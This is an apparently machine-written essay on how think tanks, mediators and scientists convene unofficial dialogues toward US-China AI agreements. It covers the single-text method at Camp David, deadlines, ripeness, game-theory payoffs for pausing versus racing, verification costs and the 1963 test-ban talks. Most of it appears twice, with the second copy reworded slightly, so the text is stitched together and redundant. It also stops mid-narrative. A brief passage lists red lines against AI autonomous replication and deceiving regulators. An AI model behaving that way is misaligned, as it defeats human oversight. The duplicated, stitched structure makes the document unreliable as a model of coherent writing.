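# How independent convenors try to broker AI agreements between governments

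## What convenors do and why governments use them

Governments negotiate international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), but people outside government often do the early work. Research institutes, private mediators, scientists and former leaders arrange first meetings, circulate first drafts and propose definitions that diplomats later adopt or ignore. The subjects range from human control over nuclear weapons to limits on frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. These outsiders can't commit a state to anything, but they have influence because they decide who meets, what the meeting covers and which draft the participants discuss.

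A convenor is a person or body that brings parties together and shapes the meeting but has no power to bind them. A mediator is more involved in the substance, carrying offers between the parties, suggesting compromises and pressing for concessions. An advocate campaigns for a particular result, such as a ban on a class of weapon. One organisation can do all of these jobs, but combining them is awkward because a government that suspects its host of having picked the answer in advance has good reason not to attend. The line between outsiders and government is also blurred. *Conducting Track II Peacemaking*, a handbook from the United States Institute of Peace, classes a private citizen whom a government appoints to mediate as part of official diplomacy. Former president Jimmy Carter has worked on those terms.

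### Official, mixed and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify meetings by who attends. Official talks (Track 1) are negotiations between government representatives, such as the 2024 meeting on AI between American and Chinese officials in Geneva. Unofficial dialogues (Track 2) are meetings of experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run such a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019.

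A mixed dialogue (Track 1.5) is an unofficial meeting in which some officials take part in a private capacity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives the example of a US-China dialogue on nuclear weapons that ran from 2004 to 2019, where think-tank experts and retired officials met serving government and military officials. A near equivalent for AI is the 2026 United Nations conference on AI, security and ethics in Geneva, although a UN body hosted it. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast conversation between the former US officials Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman recorded on the sidelines of the conference, mentions that the speakers included academics and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

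Peter Jones, in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, credits the phrase "track two" to Joseph Montville, an American foreign service officer. Montville used it in 1981 for informal contact between members of hostile groups or nations, a growing field that he worried his fellow diplomats were overlooking. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, describes track two dialogue as a place for subjects that governments are unable or unwilling to discuss in public. Unofficial talks can also become official negotiations, as did those that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization.

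### From a private meeting to a signed text

A convenor has the most control when choosing participants. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers of unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts, recommends people who will engage constructively, mostly with technical backgrounds. It also suggests adding participants from other countries so that the event looks less like a contest between two powers. If the meetings recur, the organiser has to choose between inviting new people, which spreads contacts, and keeping the same ones, which builds deeper trust.

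Convenors then set the terms of the meeting. Guest and colleagues suggest the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it. They also suggest writing a glossary of key terms, which is itself a small act of cooperation, and choosing a fairly neutral venue. Singapore and Switzerland, for example, have reasonably good relations with both the United States and China. They prefer a limited subject, because a meeting that covers every possible harm from AI leaves no time to discuss any of them in depth.

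The group may then draft a joint statement, a proposal or sometimes a full agreement. Scientists' meetings on AI have often drafted red lines, which are capabilities or uses of AI that parties agree must never be developed or allowed. According to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), one such series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, produced a statement in Beijing whose red lines included autonomous replication and the deception of regulators.

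A draft from an unofficial dialogue has no effect unless its ideas reach officials who can act on them, so the next step is to pass those ideas on, which is called transfer. Rosarie Tucci of USIP lists the usual routes as confidential briefings and memos for officials, or speeches and newspaper articles for the public. Her colleague Jennifer Staats adds that unofficial and mixed dialogues succeed most when they have some connection to the formal policy process. Claims of influence are hard to check at this stage because a private briefing leaves little public trace, and a minister who likes an idea has no particular reason to say where it came from.

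In the official negotiation that follows, diplomats bring their own instructions. The United Nations' *The Process of Negotiation*, a guide for delegates, describes most conference bargaining as work on wording, in which delegations narrow a wide range of formulations to one that no participant finds unacceptable. Negotiation goes badly without preparation. Hass calls the Biden administration's one AI meeting with China "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what the meeting would achieve.

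At the end, governments announce a result, which may be a treaty that binds the states that join it or a joint political declaration that creates no legal duty. Declarations are quicker because they need no ratification, and they have been the usual form for AI agreements.

### Tools for speed

Mark Freeman, who works on peace talks at the Institute for Integrated Transitions, argues in *Fast-Track Negotiation* (2025) that the standard method (a broad agenda, wide participation and a detailed final accord) is too slow and rarely ends in a settlement. He recommends an early "zero draft", an agenda limited to what the parties can settle soon, short agreements that leave the detail to later bodies, and facilitators who are allowed to propose solutions. This is a practitioner's argument about peace talks rather than AI, and he concedes that outside events usually matter more than the design of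 the talks. Still, it includes most of the tools that convenors use on AI in some form.

A single negotiating text is one draft that a third party writes and revises, used in place of rival drafts from each side. Simmons, in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, attributes the method to Roger Fisher, co-author of the negotiation manual *Getting to Yes*. *Overview of the One-Text Procedure*, a teaching handout, explains that only the drafter writes, while the parties may only criticise, explaining how and why the current version is unacceptable. People enjoy criticising, and their criticism reveals what they need. The drafter then revises the text and asks for more criticism. Neither side has to accept its opponent's language, and nobody has to merge two drafts.

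The famous example is the September 1978 summit at Camp David, the American presidential retreat. President Carter had invited Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel, believing he could simply help them understand each other. According to The Cairo Review's *Lessons from the Thirteen Days in September* (2019), he lost that belief within the first few minutes of their first meeting. Carter separated them and went back and forth with an American draft, which the two sides criticised in turn. The twenty-third version became the accords. One of the drafts, Saunders's *Draft Text Prepared by the Assistant Secretary of State*, already states that Sadat and Begin "have agreed on the following framework" and leaves the closing date of the summit blank.

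Accounts differ on whose idea the procedure was. *Symposium Book Club*, an online discussion of Lawrence Wright's history of the summit, traces it to a conversation between Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Fisher, who were neighbours. *Witnesses of Peace*, in The Cairo Review, credits Israel's attorney general with the suggestion. Accounts agree more on how Carter used the text. David Matz, a participant in the book club discussion, says Carter used it "like a hammer" on whichever side would not move. Carter also threatened both sides with damage to their relations with the United States. An independent convenor can copy the drafting procedure but cannot make such threats.

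In 2000 President Clinton brought Israeli and Palestinian leaders to Camp David again but failed to get an agreement. Miller, who was on the American team, recalls in *Lost in the Woods* (2020) that the team had no text of its own to organise the talks, and that on the fourth day it let the Israeli prime minister force changes to an American paper. He thinks the summit was effectively over by then. But he also says that the leaders were too weak and the issues too hard for any procedure to have worked, so the contrast with 1978 is poor evidence that the single text itself made the difference.

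A fixed deadline removes the option of waiting for a better offer and gives a leader something to blame for a concession. Carter imposed one in 1978, and the campaign for a landmine treaty in the 1990s also relied on one. The deadline has to be believable. Clinton left his summit midway for a meeting in Japan, and Miller attributes this to an unrealistic hope of forcing decisions. Deadlines may also make agreements less durable. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), a meta-analysis, found agreement more likely under high pressure, but Pinfari (2011), in *Time to Agree*, found durable settlements only where pressure was low or absent.

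A narrow agenda saves time by leaving out issues that would block agreement on the rest. The 1978 talks dealt with Israeli withdrawal from the Sinai peninsula, the settlements there and a peace treaty, while the 2000 talks included Jerusalem and the refugees. For AI, Hass and Edelman point to attacks on critical infrastructure and terrorists acquiring biological weapons, which Washington and Beijing both fear from third parties. But the narrow issue may be the one that matters least, since a government can agree not to help terrorists without conceding anything about its own programme.

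Deliberately ambiguous wording lets each government sign the same sentence and explain it differently at home. William Quandt, a White House official at Camp David, recalls in The Cairo Review's *Witnesses of Peace* that whenever the Americans wrote in something tangible, Begin refused it and they had to water it down. The negotiators also used vague nouns such as "modalities" for arrangements they could not yet define. Leaving terms unclear may lead to disputes later. Carter and the Israelis later disagreed about how long a freeze on new settlements Begin had promised, and there was no agreed written record to settle it. An AI declaration that calls for "appropriate" human control risks a similar dispute.

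A leaders' meeting can force decisions because leaders can make trades that their officials have no authority to make, and because staff need something to announce on the day. In Hass's reading, Presidents Trump and Xi created an expectation of progress at their 2026 meeting in Beijing by endorsing official AI talks, knowing they were due to meet again in Washington in September. Using meetings this way is risky, and Miller came to reject Clinton's view that trying and failing is better than not trying. Convenors can rarely summon leaders, but they can have a usable paper ready when leaders meet.

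Starting with a small group avoids the consensus rule, under which any participating state can block a decision. A coalition of willing states negotiates without waiting for those that object, and hopes that others will join later. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, repeats a standard finding from international relations that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them and the shared stake is large, and notes that a pause between two leading AI powers would meet both conditions. But a coalition without those two powers would leave out most of the development it wants to limit. A deal between only those two would confirm the complaint Edelman heard in Geneva from poorer countries, which feel they are given the rules for AI without a part in making them.

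### Ripeness

All of these tools assume that the parties want some kind of agreement. In *Ripeness*, the political scientist I. William Zartman (2000) argues that a conflict is "ripe" for negotiation when the parties perceive both a mutually hurting stalemate and a way out. A mutually hurting stalemate is a deadlock that is painful to both sides and that neither can escape by escalating. Perceiving a way out means sensing that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is willing to look for it. A recent or approaching catastrophe helps but is not essential. Ripeness is necessary for serious negotiation to begin, but it does not guarantee success.

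His examples include southern Africa, where the American diplomat Chester Crocker spent years trying to arrange the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola and South African troops from Namibia. Crocker later called the second half of 1987 the turning point, when military escalation by both sides was making the war more damaging to continue.

On this theory, AI looks unripe. The race has no obvious finishing line, so there is no stalemate while each side can still believe that more chips and better models will put it ahead. However, Zartman insists that a stalemate depends on whether the parties feel stuck, whatever the evidence, so a convenor can try to change their perceptions. Zartman's *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, a manual for mediators, includes a step for getting the parties to recognise the stalemate and the way out. Where that fails, a summary of his work by GSDRC, a research service,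 advises outsiders to position themselves as an indispensable channel and wait.

Freeman argues that there is no perfect moment to wait for, and that the only way to learn whether a counterpart is willing is to probe. Wright doubts that timing was important even at Camp David. In The Cairo Review's *Lessons from the Thirteen Days in September*, he observes that Egypt and Israel had always had incentives for peace, even in the years when they kept going to war. Zartman can reply that having an incentive is different from perceiving it, and that he never claimed ripeness was sufficient. But he also accepts that his theory cannot predict when a ripe moment will arrive, which makes it less useful to someone deciding whether to schedule talks months ahead.

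### When changing beliefs is enough

A simple calculation shows what a meeting can and cannot do. Two states each decide whether to restrain AI development or race. The table gives one state's payoffs, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates.

| | Other state restrains | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | 4 | 0 |
| This state races | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the state thinks the other will show restraint with probability p. Restraint is then worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so restraint is better when p is above two thirds. At p = 1/2, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so the state races, although it would much prefer that both held back. At p = 3/4, the values are 3 and 2.75, so a change in the state's belief about the other is enough to make it hold back.

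Convenors are most useful in what game theorists call a trust dilemma, where each side would cooperate if it were confident that the other would too. Guest and colleagues describe one way to build that confidence. If a dialogue publishes a summary showing that experts in both countries are worried about the same risks, each side has less reason to skip safety measures on the assumption that the other will not reciprocate. However, the experts' concern is only indirect evidence of what their governments will do.

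If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Restraint is then better only if p is greater than 2, which is impossible because p is a probability. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing, so reassurance doesn't help and the payoffs have to change. One way to change them is to combine verification, which means checking that the other party is keeping the agreement, with a penalty for cheating. If a state that races alone can expect to lose 2 points through detection and punishment, its payoff falls back to 3, and restraint is again the better choice when p is greater than two-thirds.

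Researchers disagree about which game-theory model fits the AI race. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because it risks war between great powers and loss of control over the system, and because even a controlled system could concentrate enough power to destroy the winner's own political order. In their example, a state gets 10 if both sides show restraint, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone shows restraint. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if the other side is more than one-ninth likely to show restraint too, so very little trust is needed.

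*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Katzke and Futerman. In its model, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability growth, so pausing makes a state worse off whatever the rival does. The formula has no term for a catastrophe that hurts both states. Katzke and Futerman get their result by making that catastrophe large, and the disagreement is mostly about its size.

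*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how two states choose between racing and pausing, depending on how they weigh the harm of losing control of AI against the advantage of winning. If they rate the harm low, both race, an outcome the paper calls "Preemption", which is most likely when the two are nearly level. If they rate it higher, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and diplomacy decides between them. The paper calls this "Trust". If they rate it higher still, both pause out of self-interest. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is limited at present but growing. Since governments act on the harm they perceive, a convenor who brings them convincing evidence of danger could change the payoffs as well as each side's beliefs about the other. That seems to me the better argument for involving scientists.

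## What convenors do and why governments use them

Governments negotiate international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), but people outside government often do the early work. Research institutes, private mediators, scientists and former leaders arrange first meetings, circulate first drafts and propose definitions that diplomats may later adopt. The subjects range from human control over nuclear weapons to limits on frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. These outsiders can't commit a state to anything, so their influence comes from choosing who meets, what they discuss and whose draft they read.

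A convenor is a person or body that brings parties together and shapes the meeting but has no power to bind them. A mediator gets more involved in the substance, carrying offers between the parties, suggesting compromises and pressing for concessions. An advocate campaigns for a particular result, such as a ban on a class of weapon. One organisation can do all three jobs, but a government that suspects its host of having picked the answer in advance has good reason not to attend. The distinction between outsiders and government is not always clear either. *Conducting Track II Peacemaking*, a handbook from the United States Institute of Peace, classifies a private citizen whom a government appoints to mediate as part of official diplomacy. Former president Jimmy Carter has worked under such an appointment.

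### Official, mixed and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify meetings by who takes part. Official talks (Track 1) are negotiations between people who speak for their governments, such as the meeting on AI that American and Chinese officials held in Geneva in 2024. Unofficial dialogues (Track 2) bring together experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security since 2019.

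A mixed dialogue (Track 1.5) is an unofficial meeting in which some officials take part in a private capacity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites a US-China dialogue on nuclear weapons from 2004 to 2019 in which think-tank experts and retired officials met with serving government and military officials. A near equivalent for AI is the 2026 United Nations conference on AI, security and ethics in Geneva, where academics and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency addressed the same audience, although a UN body hosted it. Two former US officials, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, discussed the conference in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026).

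In *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Peter Jones credits the phrase "track two" to Joseph Montville, an American foreign service officer who used it in 1981 for informal contact between members of hostile groups or nations. Montville worried that his fellow diplomats were overlooking this growing field. The UN's telecommunications agency, in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, describes such dialogue as a place for subjects that governments may be unable or unwilling to discuss in public. Unofficial talks can also turn into official negotiations, as happened with the talks that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization.

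### From a private meeting to a signed text

A convenor has the most control at the beginning, when choosing participants. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for convenors of unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts, recommends inviting people who will engage constructively, mostly with technical backgrounds. It also suggests adding participants from other countries so that the event looks less like a contest between two powers. If the meetings recur, the convenor must choose between inviting new people, which spreads contacts more widely, and keeping the same ones, which builds deeper trust.

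The convenor then sets the terms of the meeting. Guest and colleagues suggest the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it. They also suggest a fairly neutral venue, such as Singapore or Switzerland, which both have reasonably good relations with the US and China. They recommend writing a glossary of key terms, partly because writing one is itself a small act of cooperation. They prefer a limited subject, because a meeting that covers every possible harm from AI leaves no time to discuss any of them in depth.

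The group may then draft a joint statement, a proposal, or sometimes a full agreement. Some scientists' meetings on AI have drafted red lines, which are capabilities or uses of AI that parties agree never to develop or allow. According to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), one series of these meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, produced a statement in Beijing whose red lines included autonomous replication and the deception of regulators.

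A draft written in an unofficial dialogue has no effect until it reaches officials who can act on it. Passing ideas to them is called transfer. Rosarie Tucci of USIP lists the usual routes as confidential briefings and memos for officials, or speeches and newspaper articles for the public. Her colleague Jennifer Staats adds that unofficial and mixed dialogues succeed most when they have some connection to the formal policy process. Claims of influence are hard to check at this stage, because a private briefing leaves little public trace and a minister who likes an idea has no particular reason to say where it came from.

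In the official negotiation that follows, diplomats bring their own instructions. The United Nations' guide for delegates, *The Process of Negotiation*, describes most conference bargaining as work on wording, in which delegations narrow a wide range of formulations to one that no participant finds unacceptable. Talks go badly without preparation. In the Brookings podcast, Hass calls the Biden administration's one AI meeting with China "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what the meeting would achieve.

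At the end, governments announce either a treaty, which binds the states that join it, or a declaration, a joint political statement that creates no legal duty. Declarations are quicker because they need no ratification, and they have been the usual form for AI agreements.

### Tools for speed

*Fast-Track Negotiation* (Freeman, 2025), a white paper about ending wars, argues that the standard method (a broad agenda, wide participation, a detailed final accord) is too slow and rarely ends in a settlement. Freeman wants an early "zero draft", an agenda limited to what the parties can settle soon, short agreements that leave the detail to later bodies, and facilitators who are allowed to propose solutions. He writes as a practitioner and concedes that outside events usually matter more than the design of the talks. Several of the tools that convenors use in AI talks appear in the paper in some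 form.

A single negotiating text is one draft that a third party writes and revises in response to criticism from each side. Simmons's *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text* attributes the method to Roger Fisher, co-author of the negotiation manual *Getting to Yes*. *Overview of the One-Text Procedure*, a teaching handout, explains that the parties may only criticise the draft, saying how and why it is unacceptable. People criticise readily, and in doing so they reveal what they need. The drafter then revises the text and asks for criticism again. Neither side has to accept its opponent's language, and there are no rival drafts to merge.

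A famous example is the September 1978 summit at Camp David, the American presidential retreat. President Carter invited Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel, believing he could simply help them understand each other. According to The Cairo Review's *Lessons from the Thirteen Days in September* (2019), he gave up that belief within the first few minutes of their first meeting. He separated them and took an American draft back and forth for each side to criticise in turn. They accepted the twenty-third version. Saunders's *Draft Text Prepared by the Assistant Secretary of State*, one of the American drafts, already states that Sadat and Begin "have agreed on the following framework" and leaves the closing date of the summit blank.

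Accounts differ on whose idea the procedure was. *Symposium Book Club*, an online discussion of Lawrence Wright's history of the summit, traces it to a conversation between Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Fisher, who were neighbours. The Cairo Review's *Witnesses of Peace* attributes it to Israel's attorney general. David Matz, a participant in the online discussion, says Carter used the text "like a hammer" on whichever side would not move. Carter also threatened both sides with damage to their relations with the United States. An independent convenor can copy the drafting procedure but cannot make such threats.

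In 2000 President Clinton brought Israeli and Palestinian leaders to Camp David, where the 1978 talks had been held, but they failed to reach an agreement. Miller, who was on the American team, recalls in *Lost in the Woods* (2020) that the team had no text of its own to organise the talks, and that on the fourth day it let the Israeli prime minister force changes to an American paper. He thinks the summit was effectively over by then. But he also says that the leaders were too weak and the issues too hard for any procedure to have worked, so the contrast with 1978 is, by itself, poor evidence that using a single text helps.

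A fixed deadline stops negotiators from waiting for a better offer and gives leaders something to blame for concessions. Carter imposed one in 1978, and the 1990s campaign for a landmine treaty also relied on one. The deadline has to be believable. Clinton left his summit midway for a meeting in Japan, which Miller attributes partly to an unrealistic hope of forcing decisions. Deadlines may also make agreements less durable. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), a meta-analysis, found agreement more likely under high time pressure, but Pinfari's *Time to Agree* (2011) found durable settlements only where time pressure was low or absent.

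A narrow agenda saves time by leaving out issues that would block agreement on the rest. The 1978 talks dealt with Israeli withdrawal from the Sinai peninsula, the settlements there and a peace treaty, while the 2000 agenda included Jerusalem and the refugees. For AI, Hass and Edelman point to attacks on critical infrastructure and terrorists acquiring biological weapons, which the United States and China both fear from third parties. The drawback is that the easiest issues may matter least. A government can agree to keep AI away from terrorists without conceding anything about its own programme.

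Deliberately ambiguous wording lets governments sign the same sentence and explain it differently at home. William Quandt, a White House official at Camp David, recalls in The Cairo Review's *Witnesses of Peace* that whenever the Americans wrote in something tangible, Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin refused it, and they had to water it down. The negotiators also used vague nouns such as "modalities" for arrangements they could not yet define. The parties may have to fight later over whatever they leave vague. An AI declaration that calls for "appropriate" human control can attract signatures without settling what any government has to do.

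A leaders' meeting can force decisions because leaders can make trades that their officials have no authority to make, and because staff need something to announce on the day. In Hass's view, Presidents Trump and Xi created an expectation of progress by September when they endorsed official AI talks at their 2026 meeting in Beijing, because they knew they were due to meet again in Washington that month. Relying on a leaders' meeting is risky, and Miller came to reject Clinton's view that trying and failing is better than not trying. Convenors can rarely summon leaders, but they can have a usable paper ready when leaders meet.

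Starting with a small group avoids the consensus rule, under which any participating state can block a decision. A coalition of willing states negotiates without waiting for those that object, and hopes that others will join later. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, repeats a standard finding from international relations that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few players and the shared stake is large, and notes that a pause agreed between two leading AI powers would meet both conditions. But a coalition without those two powers would leave out most of the development it wants to limit. A deal between only those two would confirm the complaint Edelman heard in Geneva from poorer countries, that they receive the rules of AI but have no part in making them.

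### Ripeness

All of these tools depend on the parties wanting some kind of agreement. The political scientist I. William Zartman (2000) argues in *Ripeness* that a conflict is "ripe" for negotiation when two conditions hold. First, the parties perceive a mutually hurting stalemate, a deadlock that is painful to both and that neither can escape by escalating. Second, they perceive a way out, meaning they sense that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is willing to look for it. A recent or approaching catastrophe helps but is not essential. Ripeness is necessary for serious negotiation to begin, but it does not guarantee that the negotiation will succeed.

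His examples include southern Africa, where the American diplomat Chester Crocker spent years trying to arrange the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola and South African troops from Namibia. Crocker later called the second half of 1987 the turning point, when the situation "ripened". Further fighting had confirmed a military stalemate by late June 1988.

On this theory AI looks unripe, because a race produces no stalemate while each side can still believe that more chips and better models will put it ahead. However, Zartman insists that a stalemate depends on whether the parties feel stuck, whatever the evidence. A convenor can therefore try to change the parties' perception. Zartman's *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, a manual for mediators, includes a step for inducing them to recognise the stalemate and the way out. A summary of his work by GSDRC, a research service, suggests that if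 the moment is still wrong, outsiders position themselves as an indispensable channel for later.

Freeman argues that there is no perfect moment to wait for, and that the only way to learn whether a counterpart is willing is to probe. Wright doubts the importance of timing even at Camp David. In The Cairo Review's *Lessons from the Thirteen Days in September*, he observes that Egypt and Israel had always had incentives for peace, even when they kept going to war. Zartman can reply that having incentives for peace is different from perceiving them, and that he never claimed ripeness was sufficient. But he accepts that his theory cannot predict when a ripe moment will arrive, which makes it less useful to someone deciding whether to schedule talks.

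### When changing beliefs is enough

A small calculation shows what a meeting can and cannot do. Two states each decide whether to restrain AI development or to race. The table gives one state's payoffs, which are illustrative numbers rather than estimates.

| | Other state restrains | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | 4 | 0 |
| This state races | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the state thinks the other will hold back with probability p. Restraint is then worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so restraint is better when p is above two thirds. At p = 1/2, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so the state races, although it would much prefer that both held back. If only its belief about the other changes, so that p = 3/4, restraint is worth 3 and racing 2.75, and the state holds back.

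Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, and it is where a convenor is most useful. Guest and colleagues describe how a dialogue can help by publishing a summary showing that experts in both countries worry about the same risks. Each side then has less reason to skip safety measures on the assumption that the other will not reciprocate. But the experts' concerns are only indirect evidence of what their governments will do.

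If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Restraint beats it only if p is greater than 2, which is impossible because p is a probability. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing. Reassurance therefore achieves nothing, and the payoffs themselves have to change. One way to change them is to combine verification, which is checking that the other party is keeping an agreement, with a penalty for cheating. If a state that races alone can expect to lose 2 points through detection and punishment, its payoff falls back to 3, and restraint is again the better choice when p is greater than two-thirds.

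Analysts disagree about which game the AI race resembles. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because it risks war between great powers and loss of control over the system, and because even a controlled system could concentrate enough power to wreck the winner's own political order. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a state that sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will also show restraint.

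*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains a model opposite to Katzke and Futerman's. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability growth, so pausing makes a state worse off whatever the rival does. This conclusion follows from the formula, which leaves out any catastrophe that would hurt both sides. Katzke and Futerman get their result by assuming that such a catastrophe would be large.

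*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster and varies the disaster's cost. When the states rate that cost low compared with the advantage of winning, both race. This outcome, called "Preemption", is most likely when the two are nearly level. At a higher cost, a "Trust" world can appear, in which a joint pause and a joint race are both stable and diplomacy decides between them. At a still higher cost, both pause out of self-interest. In another case, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is limited but growing. Since governments act on the cost they perceive, a convenor who brings them convincing evidence of danger could change their perceived payoffs as well as their beliefs about the other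 side.

If verification is necessary, its cost matters. In Gan's model, a pause can last only while each country's gain from it at least covers the cost of monitoring strict enough to discourage cheating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheat could catch up faster each month and the monitoring has to improve. In his worked example, which uses assumed payoffs, the pause is sustainable for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives reasons to expect high costs, since developers can copy model weights and train in secret, while Katzke and Futerman reply that nobody can hide the construction of a huge data centre. Both may be right, because a satellite can find the building without showing what the chips inside are computing.

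### What officials gain from outsiders, and what they still have to do themselves

The reason officials mention most readily is deniability, which means a government can disown an idea explored by people who do not represent it. Edelman, who has worked on both sides of the arrangement, says in the Brookings podcast that participants can look for overlap between two countries' policies while their governments remain free to walk away. The protection is uneven. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties, on average, than American ones, which affects what they can say and how others interpret it.

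Governments also use convenors because officials lack time. Edelman points out that serving officials cannot sit through 100-hour dialogues or write 50-page studies of every question. Tracci (2019) argues in *Outsourcing Diplomacy* that foreign ministries in general are short of resources and politically constrained. Outsiders can also keep meeting when official relations break down. In AI, they have expertise that governments lack, because companies and universities built the technology and no state has a monopoly on it.

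Governments do not always welcome convenors' help. Officials may see a private dialogue as an unauthorised attempt to conduct foreign policy. Guest and colleagues warn that participants' careers can suffer if their co-workers think they are too friendly with an adversary. Technical experts at a safety meeting may also give away knowledge about how to build more powerful systems.

Independent convenors lack the authority of governments. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that states still make the decisive choices about international AI commitments, even in forums that seat companies and campaigners beside them. This includes setting the agenda, the stage at which convenors most often claim influence. Convenors also cannot enforce agreements. A research institute can design an inspection scheme, but it cannot order a company to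 admit the inspectors or impose sanctions on a state that turns them away.

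## Private go-betweens in Cold War negotiations, 1955–1988

Private convenors worked on arms control for decades before anyone negotiated about AI. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein published a manifesto calling on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat then founded the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where the first one took place in 1957. Organisers of AI scientists' meetings still cite these conferences as a model. Other private citizens carried messages between leaders, explained mining economics to diplomats and, in 1986, installed American instruments near a Soviet nuclear test site.

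In three of these efforts, governments were deadlocked over a number: how many inspections a test ban needed, how much a company should pay to mine the seabed, and how large the other side's nuclear explosions had been. Outsiders with technical knowledge have an obvious opportunity to help in such disputes, but it is harder to establish how far they changed governments' positions.

### The 1963 test ban and the number of inspections

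The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958. Tests in the air were fairly easy to detect because they scattered radioactive debris. Underground tests were much harder to detect because the tremor from a small one looks like an earthquake from a distance. Scientific experts met in Geneva that summer to study detection methods, including air sampling and seismic recording, according to the National Security Archive. Western governments concluded that inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Soviet leaders replied that instruments were enough, and Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records their complaint in 1961 that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

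The American inspection quota came from a rule of thumb, which Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963). The rule called for one inspection for every five tremors that the instruments could not identify. Soviet scientists had estimated that their country had no more than 60 unidentified tremors a year, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, and 100 tremors would give 20 inspections. By late 1962, better detection research had let the Americans lower their quota to between eight and ten.

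The Soviet government did not derive its figure this way. It thought the right number of inspections was zero and regarded offering two or three as a political concession. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history of the talks that draws on interviews with many of the Americans involved, dates the first Soviet offer of three inspections to July 1960. The Soviet government withdrew that offer in November 1961. A year later, it again offered two or three.

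| Date | American figure | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 at the lowest | 3 |

If 60 tremors a year remain unidentified and inspectors choose among them at random, a secret test has a 5 per cent chance of being inspected under a quota of three, and about 17 per cent under a quota of ten. Inspectors would presumably choose better than at random. But Dean told Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, that a quota of three was really a quota of one, because the Americans could never risk being without an inspection in reserve.

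At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, three American and three Soviet participants signed a recommendation for unmanned seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes", as a way to reduce the need for inspections. The Federation of American Scientists described the plan the following March. Sealed recording equipment would sit in earthquake zones, and an international body or the other side would supervise the equipment and the collection of its data. Stations close to the tremors might identify more of them as earthquakes, leaving fewer for inspectors to visit.

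The idea reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, within three weeks. In a letter to President Kennedy on 28 September, published as *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), he said he would accept this "mechanical control without men", with two or three stations on Soviet territory. He added that the scientists already agreed, so governments could move quickly.

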